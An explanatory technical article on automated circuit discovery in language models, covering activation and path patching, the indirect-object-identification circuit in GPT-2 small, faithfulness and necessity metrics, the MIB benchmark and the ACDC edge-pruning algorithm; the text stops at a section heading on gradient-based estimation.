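# Automated circuit discovery with reinforcement learning and other learned search methods

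## Circuits, and how researchers find them by hand

Automated circuit discovery uses search programs to find the parts of a neural network that produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network implements. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, or of the connections between them, that researchers think produces the behaviour. Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, switching off one part at a time, checking how the output changed, and slowly piecing together a diagram. Programs now do much of that searching, and the newest include agents that learn which parts to keep through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

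Researchers in the wider field have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to problems more directly related to the safety of advanced AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

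### A language model as a graph

Most work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

Each token starts as a vector of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At a given position, it computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and each earlier one, and converts the matches into weights. It then uses these weights to sum the value vectors at those positions, so the queries and keys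 determine where the head reads from and the values determine what information it moves. An MLP processes each position separately.

What makes the whole thing tractable is that no layer overwrites the vector. Layers only add to it. If *x*ᵢ is the vector entering layer *i*, then

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + (sum of the 12 head outputs) + (MLP output).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own. A head in layer 9 therefore reads the output of a head in layer 2 as directly as that of a head in layer 8.

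This gives a computation graph whose nodes are the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, plus the embedding at one end and the output at the other. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. A head in layer *i* (counting from 0) can take input from the embedding, 12*i* earlier heads and *i* earlier MLPs, which makes 1 + 13*i* sources. Each source has three edges to the head, because the head has separate query, key and value inputs. Over all the heads, this comes to 31,320 edges. The MLPs, which also take input from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014 and the output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure as 32,000.

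The number of edges depends on how finely the model is divided. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, and GPT-2 small then has about 590,000 edges on short sentences. Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, has more than 25 million.

A circuit *C* is a subgraph of the model *M*. It also defines a function, where *C*(*x*) is the output on input *x* when everything in *M* outside *C* is switched off. This definition is ambiguous because "switched off" can mean several things.

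### Switching a component off

The next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should be "John", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild* and described the most detailed circuit found by hand at the time. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

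Such a prompt, which elicits the behaviour, is called the clean input. The corrupted input is the same prompt with a minimal change that stops it from eliciting the behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". None of the names is the obvious answer, because none is repeated.

Ablation means switching a component off by replacing its activation, the vector it outputs. One such component is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0), which pushes the output towards "John" on the clean prompt. Researchers commonly replace the activation in one of three ways.

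- **Zero ablation** puts in a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the head's average output over many corrupted prompts from the same template. The average still carries the information that some name belongs here, but no longer which one.
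- **Resample ablation** puts in the head's output on one corrupted prompt, such as the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie. The researcher repeats this over many prompts and averages the damage.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many separate activations. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network.

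Researchers average over corrupted prompts because the clean prompts always repeat a name, so an average over clean prompts would preserve the repetition that the circuit has to detect. More generally, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what is constant. This usefully leaves generic grammar intact, but it also makes every circuit relative to a choice of prompts. A component that signals "a name comes next" behaves the same for John as for Alice, so these ablations will leave it out of the IOI circuit, however much the model depends on it.

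### Patching activations and paths

Resample ablation is one case of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. To patch head 9.9, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the clean prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the logit difference between John and Mary falls, the head was carrying information the model uses for the task. The researcher then repeats this for every other head.

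Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a single clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose a component C needs input from both A and B. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so patching in that direction identifies both. Restoring only A in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupt. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Corrupting A in a clean run has no effect, because B still supplies the input C needs, and a researcher who patches in that direction alone will conclude that neither matters. The IOI circuit contains an example of this.

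The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, changing all three names is suited to finding every relevant component. Changing only the last name, so that Alice gives the drink and John and Mary each appear once, finds the components specific to the repetition. Changing the names but keeping the repetition finds where the model represents the names themselves.

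Ordinary patching has a further weakness. A changed activation affects everything downstream of it, so a large effect does not reveal whether the component acts on the output directly or through some other component. Path patching restricts the change to chosen paths. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 influences the query of head 9.9. The procedure of Wang and colleagues takes four runs of the model:

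1. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with head 8.6 set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record the query that head 9.9 would have computed.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing nothing except that head 9.9 receives the recorded query. Read off the logit difference.

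Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from 8.6 to 9.9 that passes through another head. The MLPs stay unfrozen, so "direct" here includes routes through MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to test any set of paths from input to output at once.

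### The circuit for indirect object identification

A person could do the IOI task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes that does roughly this. They worked backward from the output, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found.

They began by patching the path from every head to the final output. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. All three attend strongly from the last word of the prompt to "John". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights in isolation. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*. The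 same patching also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the right name. The researchers could only guess that these *negative name movers* make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

To find out why the name movers attend to John and not to Mary, researchers next patched paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When all four were corrupted, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "Mary". So in the intact model, these heads steer attention away from the repeated subject, which is why they are called *S-inhibition heads*.

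The researchers then separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They built prompts that reversed or scrambled each signal separately and patched in the results. The logit difference was close to 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and *t* is 1 for a correct name signal, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, so the heads mostly pass along where the name to avoid is.

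S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", not the first, so some earlier head must have brought the first one's position there. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four more heads. Two are *duplicate-token heads*, which attend from the second "Mary" back to the first. The other two attend to the word just after the first "Mary". These are *induction heads*, a type already known from other models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Induction heads depend on *previous-token heads*, which record at each position what came just before. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys revealed two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. A check on the S-inhibition heads' keys added one weaker duplicate-token head and two weaker induction heads.

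To check that they had missed no copies, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though removing these heads should have destroyed the behaviour. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over their role, and the researchers added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit as *backup name movers*. This kind of self-repair, in which one component compensates for the loss of another, is a serious problem for any search that judges components one at a time.

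The 26 heads alone keep 87% of the model's logit difference. They also led to a prediction that, if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, and the model's rate of preferring the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned the subject again instead, so the increase did not come merely from adding a sentence. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. A larger limitation is that their account leaves out the MLPs, although ablating every MLP after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

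### The workflow, and the step that programs take over

Conmy and colleagues looked at how several such studies had proceeded and found the same three steps in each:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric for how well the model performs.
2. Choose the level of detail, for example whole heads or single neurons, with or without separate token positions. This fixes the computation graph.
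3. Patch, over and over, to remove as many unneeded components and edges as possible.

Researchers then repeat the process with different prompts or a different level of detail until the explanation satisfies them. This can take a while even in a tiny model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads on a transformer with 16 heads and no MLPs. The paths in that account together explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths that carry the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 49%.

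The search programs automate the third step. People still choose the behaviour, prompts, metric and graph, and a poor choice of any of these will spoil the result however good the search is. People also have to explain what each part of the finished circuit does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls the search for a minimal subgraph "circuit discovery" and reserves "mechanistic interpretability" for explaining what the subgraph's parts do. Conmy and colleagues also left the explaining to researchers, though they hoped programs would eventually do it too.

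Even a perfect search for the IOI circuit would return only a list of heads and edges, without explaining that some heads copy names or point at positions. Researchers worked that out by studying attention patterns, testing heads on random tokens and building special prompts. Language models can now attempt this part, but the IOI circuit is a bad test because it is so well known that a model could describe it from published work without finding anything itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sets out the circuit's head classes and refers to the "canonical" heads in published work. GPT-5 wrongly credits that work to Anthropic, though most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

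### Why a program cannot try every circuit

Testing every possible circuit and keeping the smallest that performs the task would in principle complete the third step, but there are far too many circuits to test. Each of the 32,491 edges is either in or out, which makes 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Even if the size is fixed in advance at 68 edges, the size of one circuit that Conmy and colleagues' program returned, there are about 10²¹⁰ possible circuits. Choosing whole heads instead of edges still leaves too many. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to pick 26 heads out of 144, and a computer that tested a million of them every second would need more than 900 trillion years.

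So every practical method takes a shortcut. The obvious one is to test each edge separately, which takes only 32,491 measurements. But backup components make the results unreliable, because the importance of one edge depends on which others are still present. A better search has to make a sequence of choices, each based on the earlier ones.

Reinforcement learning is a general method for learning to make such sequences of choices. The program that makes the choices is called the *agent*. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, which here might record which edges remain and how well the reduced model performs. It then takes an *action*, such as removing an edge, and receives a new state and a *reward*. The reward is a number defined by the designer, for instance one that is higher for a circuit that is small and still performs the task. The rule that maps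 states to actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training runs the agent through many attempts and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high total reward become more probable. Because the total includes later rewards, a policy can learn to make a removal that brings no immediate reward but leads to a higher one several steps later. The agent optimises only the reward, so whether its circuits explain anything depends on how well the reward measures what researchers want from a circuit.

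## How a candidate circuit is scored

Any automated search, with or without reinforcement learning, is only as good as the score it optimises. If there is a way to raise the score without reproducing the model's behaviour, a good enough search will find it. The details of scoring therefore matter more than they did when a person built the circuit and could notice odd results.

### Faithfulness

Nearly all of these programs use some version of faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. Let *m* be a measure of performance on the task, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. Then *m*(full) is the value for the intact model, *m*(empty) the value with every component ablated, and *m*(*C*) the value with everything outside the circuit *C* ablated. Normalised faithfulness is

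faithfulness(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty)).

A circuit that performs only as well as the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the intact model scores 1. The formula also allows scores below 0 or above 1.

On the IOI task, *m*(full) for GPT-2 small is 3.56. Suppose that *m*(empty) is 0 and that a circuit contains the name movers but omits the two negative name movers, the heads that lower the logit of the right name. The circuit's logit difference might be 4.61, which means odds of about 100 to 1 for the right name, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model. Its faithfulness would then be 4.61 / 3.56 = 1.29, higher than the 1 that a perfect copy of the model would score, because the circuit omits part of the mechanism.

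A version based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not have this problem. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The score is

KL faithfulness(*C*) = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL is the divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, and KL_cut is the same quantity with every edge cut. If we count only the two names in the example above, KL is about 0.011 and KL_cut about 0.567, so the circuit scores 0.98. KL divergence is never negative, so no circuit can score above 1, and making the right answer too likely lowers the score just as making it too unlikely does.

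KL divergence accounts for every token the model could produce. A circuit that made "the" the most likely next word could keep the right logit difference between John and Mary but would score badly on KL. However, KL also penalises a circuit for failing to reproduce parts of the output that have little to do with the task.

### Errors that cancel

Because *m* is an average over prompts, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 1, even though it is off by 4 on each prompt and gives the two names equal logits on the second.

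*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scored the hand-built IOI circuit on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did systematically better on prompts that name the repeated person first ("John and Mary ... John gave") than on prompts that name that person second. The paper recommends evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

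The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the ratio. Wang and colleagues averaged them over all prompts first, then divided the circuit's average by the model's, and got 87%. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Small denominators can inflate this kind of average. If the model's logit difference on some prompt is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%.

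This becomes a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to explain a single answer, because there is then no average to hide behind. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits behind individual multiple-choice answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They took *m* to be the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, and *m*(empty) to be the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question. These are three of their marketing questions:

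| Question | *m*(full) | *m*(empty) | *m*(*C*) | Faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the model does only 0.12 better on the original than on the corrupted version, so a modest error more than doubles the score. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted version than on the original. This makes the denominator negative, so a circuit that does worse than the model scores above 1.

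The last column is the replacement that Wu and Barez propose, normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF(*C*) = 1 − min( |*m*(full) − *m*(*C*)| / |*m*(full) − *m*(empty)|, 1 ).

This score stays between 0 and 1 and treats errors above and below the model's performance alike, which makes it much safer to report than the usual ratio. Its weakness as a search target is that every circuit with a large enough error gets exactly 0, so a search that starts among bad circuits would have no way to rank them.

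### Completeness and minimality

The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself, so faithfulness cannot settle which components belong. Wang and colleagues used two further criteria.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model react alike to further damage. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the difference

|*m*(*C* without *K*) − *m*(full without *K*)|

should be small. Consider an IOI circuit that leaves out the backup name movers, and let *K* be the three name movers. The full model loses only 5% of its logit difference when these are ablated, which leaves about 3.4. The circuit has nothing left to copy the name with and falls to around zero or below. The gap of at least 3.4 shows that something is missing, even though the circuit may have been perfectly faithful before the damage.

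Minimality asks whether every component earns its place. For each component *v* in the circuit there should be some subset *K* of the other components for which

|*m*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *m*(*C* without *K*)|

is large. The subset is there because of components like the backup name movers. Removing one of them alone changes very little, but once the name movers are gone its removal matters, so it counts as part of a minimal circuit.

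Nobody can check either criterion in full, since 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets from a greedy search for the worst case. The greedy search found subsets where the circuit and the model behaved quite differently. An automated search that has to score thousands of candidates can run even fewer of these checks on each one, so it usually replaces the minimality test with the size of the circuit, which is easy to compute.

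### Necessity and task specificity

A cheaper way to find out whether the model depends on a circuit is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call the resulting measure of necessity "kill":

kill(*C*) = (*m*(full) − *m*(full without *C*)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty)).

The score is 0 when the model loses nothing and 1 when ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every candidate component. In the main experiments the candidates are the attention heads, so *m*(empty) is measured with all the heads patched and the MLPs still computing.

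A circuit's kill and faithfulness scores can differ sharply, because the circuit can support the behaviour by itself while backups elsewhere in the model preserve the behaviour when the circuit is removed. The three name movers are an extreme example. Removing them reduces the logit difference by 5%, so their kill score is about 0.05.

A high kill score has its own ambiguity, because destroying something the model needs for everything will also destroy the task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched only the first-layer MLP of GPT-2 small, every task they were testing collapsed. That MLP would have a kill score near 1 for IOI without being in any sense the IOI mechanism. Their "net" score therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

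net(*C*) = min(1, kill(*C*)) − average over other tasks *j* of max(0, kill*ⱼ*(*C*)).

Suppose ablating a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on the circuit's own task and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 on four others. The negative score means the ablation slightly improved that task, and the formula counts it as 0 so it can't offset harm elsewhere. The average damage to the other tasks is therefore 0.25, and the net score is 0.65. Because the first term is capped, a circuit gets no extra credit for doing more damage than ablating everything.

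The correction changes how methods compare. On Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients, matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks. But its net score was negative on three of the five, meaning that removing its circuit for a task hurt performance on the other tasks more than on that task. It ranked many of the same heads at the top for different tasks, with an average overlap between tasks of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for rankings made by patching each head directly.

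Net still depends on which other tasks are in the comparison. There were four other tasks for the larger models and only three for GPT-2 small, which can barely do the fifth task. If a circuit damages an ability that these tasks don't test, its Net score doesn't fall.

### Scores across circuit sizes

Most search methods rank all the components or edges, and a researcher can cut the ranking off at any size. A method could look excellent at one size and poor at another, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, scores circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.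 It includes only combinations of task and model where the full model is right at least 75% of the time. One test set is private, and for IOI it contains names and objects that are not in the public training and test data.

Let *f*(*k*) be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the model. MIB summarises the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*.

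CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. As long as faithfulness never exceeds 1, the two add up to 1 and carry the same information. Above 1, they rank circuits differently. At a size where faithfulness is 1.5, a circuit scores better on CPR than an exact match would, but worse on CMD, which counts the 0.5 excess as error.

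Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help the model perform well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. That makes CMD more relevant when circuit discovery is meant to explain the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly identify strong negative components, because including those components in small circuits lowers faithfulness. This objection seems fair for small circuits, where a couple of negative heads can outweigh the few positive ones chosen so far. But CPR favours leaving such heads out at every circuit size, which in the IOI case would mean never finding the negative name movers.

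Both summaries also measure circuit size on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate the score, a flaw that *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out for CPR. Circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model make up half of the total area, while those below 1%, which might be small enough for a person to understand, make up less than a hundredth. Even a random ordering of components gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness stays near 0 up to half the model and then has to rise to 1 by the time the circuit includes the entire model.

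The circuit recognition score (CRS) of Vaidyanathan and colleagues addresses this by averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale. For sizes ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < ... and any score *h*, which can be faithfulness, kill or net,

CRS(*h*) = Σ *w*ⱼ min(1, *h*(ℓⱼ)) / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where the weight *w*ⱼ is the local spacing of log ℓⱼ. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the model now counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

Which of two faithfulness curves ranks higher can depend on the metric used to summarise them. The researchers give two curves for Qwen3-1.7B on subject–verb agreement (choosing "have" after "The friends"). The first shows the behaviour recovered from the smallest circuits onward. The second stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the candidates, and then overshoots. Anyone who wants a small circuit would surely choose the first curve, but it scores higher only on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).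 The second scores higher on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and very slightly higher on 1 − CMD (0.95 against 0.94).

CRS caps every value at 1, so a circuit with three times the model's logit difference scores as well as an exact match. Arora and colleagues propose a related measure, compactness, which also uses a logarithmic scale but replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer. This removes the overshoot problem but ignores partial effects too weak to change the answer. All four summaries have limitations, which is a good reason to report more than one.

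### How the ablation changes the score

Every formula above contains *m*(*C*) or *m*(empty), and both depend on how the researcher switches components off. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes or edges, what replacement value they used, which token positions they ablated, and in several other ways.

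To see how much this mattered, the researchers re-scored the IOI circuit. The original 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with each head kept only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Several changes moved that number:

- Ablating edges in place of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
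- Ignoring token positions, so that each component was either kept everywhere or ablated everywhere, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more corrupted prompts in the mean ablation raised it.

The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%. If they had measured the circuit that way, they might have trusted it less or included different edges.

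The ablation method also changes the zero point, which is the score when the whole model is ablated. In one of the re-tested studies, the task was to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about a third, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the patched activations carried that sport's signal.

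The clearest example is a tiny transformer that the researchers compiled from a program, so they knew its true algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which removes the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it because position is the same in every prompt. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in the correct circuit and found that three search methods failed to recover that circuit fully, but all three methods used or approximated resample ablation. When the researchers removed the edge from the reference circuit and ran all three methods on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

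So a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until someone also specifies the ablation. The right ablation depends on whether the circuit is meant to include parts of the task that stay constant across prompts, such as the signal that a name comes next.

MIB has since set one procedure for everybody, in which ablated components take the values they have on a given counterfactual prompt. This makes scores comparable but doesn't show that the procedure is right, and it favours searches that use the same ablation. Arad and colleagues report results for one gradient-based method, edge attribution patching (EAP), run with different ablations during the search. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD is 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation, and 0.30 with optimal ablation, which uses a learned replacement value. Counterfactual ablation gives a better CMD than mean ablation in all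 eleven combinations of model and task in their results. The pattern is much less regular for CPR.

Other researchers no longer rely on a single score. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs six diagnostics on each circuit by default.

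### The MIB leaderboard

The 2025 shared task, a public competition attached to the BlackboxNLP workshop, was the first organised test of MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. A team that averaged the edge scores of four existing methods did best on CPR, scoring 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for patching every edge exactly. A team that discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data did especially well on CMD, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The results table has many empty cells, and the organisers did not compare how much compute the methods needed.

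Methods also have limited room left to improve on CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, the better methods from before the competition already had 0.03, and the best entries reached 0.02.

The entry with a CPR of 2.43 also has a CMD of 0.03 on the same task and model. These scores must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The method most likely ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which leaves out the negative ones, and by absolute score for CMD. Good results on both metrics may therefore come from different circuits.

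The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. In September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that their method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), ranked first with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a ranking of components by gradient descent, and for this benchmark they trained it to maximise the logit difference itself, with no penalty for exceeding the model's. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, was 5.6 times that of an exact copy of the model.

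Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the circuits of heads and MLPs released by the MAttr team owed most of their lead on CPR to overshoot. Over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD added up to 1.0 for these circuits, an average CMD of about 0.92, and to 9.1 for the researchers' own method, JuntaLearner. Random circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75 in the shared task, which used a different test set. However, the MAttr team built its circuits for CPR, and on average their faithfulness rises earlier than that of JuntaLearner's circuits, which gives MAttr the higher CRS for faithfulness on MIB. MAttr's high CMD therefore doesn't show that its ranking is worse than chance.

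## Automated search by edge removal and gradient attribution

Most programs that search for circuits either remove edges from the model and measure the effect, or use gradients to estimate that effect. Both methods are simpler than a trained agent, so a learned search is worth training only if it outperforms them.

### Removing edges one at a time

The best-known program of the first kind is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues released in 2023. It automates the backward search that Wang and colleagues did by hand for IOI. A researcher supplies the computation graph, matching sets of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

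1. Run the corrupted prompts and save every activation. The current circuit *H* starts as the whole model *M*.
2. Go to the output node, pick one of the edges entering it, and cut that edge, so that it carries its value from the corrupted run.
3. Run the clean prompts and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the cut circuit.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
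5. Do the same for every other edge into that node, then move back to the next node, and continue until no nodes remain.

The test in step 4 for an edge *e* is

KL(*M*, *H* without *e*) − KL(*M*, *H*) < τ.

The comparison is with the current circuit, not the full model, so τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Small amounts of damage can add up over thousands of removals. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

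ACDC tests each edge in the circuit left after earlier removals, so it can detect some effects that testing every edge in the intact model would miss. For instance, once ACDC has cut a name mover, the backup name movers start to matter, and it may keep them. But ACDC never reverses a decision to keep or remove an edge, so the result can depend on the order in which it tests edges.

Suppose component D receives edges from A, B and C. On the clean prompt, A sends 2, B sends 1 and C sends 1. On the corrupted prompt, all three send 0. D outputs the sum of its inputs, capped at 2. For simplicity, the test is whether D's output changes by less than 0.5. With every edge in place, the sum is 4 and D outputs 2.

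| Order | First cut | Second cut | Third cut | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A: output stays 2, remove | B: output falls to 1, keep | C: output falls to 1, keep | B and C |
| B, C, A | B: output stays 2, remove | C: output stays 2, remove | A: output falls to 0, keep | A |

ACDC returns edges B and C if it tests A first, and A alone in any other order. Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, but they have different sizes and share no edges. Someone who saw only the circuit with B and C would not know that A was involved.

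Conmy and colleagues built a similar case into a toy transformer where either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the head it reached first and kept the other. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. Head numbering within a layer is arbitrary, but the researchers got better results in a two-layer model with induction heads by reversing the head order.

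### What ACDC found

On IOI, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. This run used 50 prompts from a single template and a graph that did not separate queries, keys and values, and took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The circuit lacked the negative name movers, which appeared only when the researchers lowered τ from 0.0575 to about 0.004. That left 443 edges and also brought in several heads not in the hand-built circuit. It is hard to tell whether ACDC included those extra heads by mistake or Wang and colleagues overlooked them.

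The other well-known result is for the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and recovered all five component types in their circuit.

These results depended heavily on the metric. Conmy and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well ACDC separates the edges of a hand-built circuit from all the others. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On IOI, ACDC's AUC was 0.87 with KL divergence but only 0.59 with the logit difference. On greater-than, replacing KL divergence with the task's own metric lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. One reason for the lower IOI score is that a program that only checks for a loss of performance will cut the negative name movers at any threshold.

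Hand-built circuits are also an unreliable standard for judging individual edges. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges because Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, although nobody had tested most of those edges separately.

ACDC's main practical drawback is that it is slow, since it needs a forward pass (one run of the model over the prompts) for every edge it tests. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the compute required rises quickly with model size. Even on GPT-2 small, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

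### Estimating every edge from one gradient

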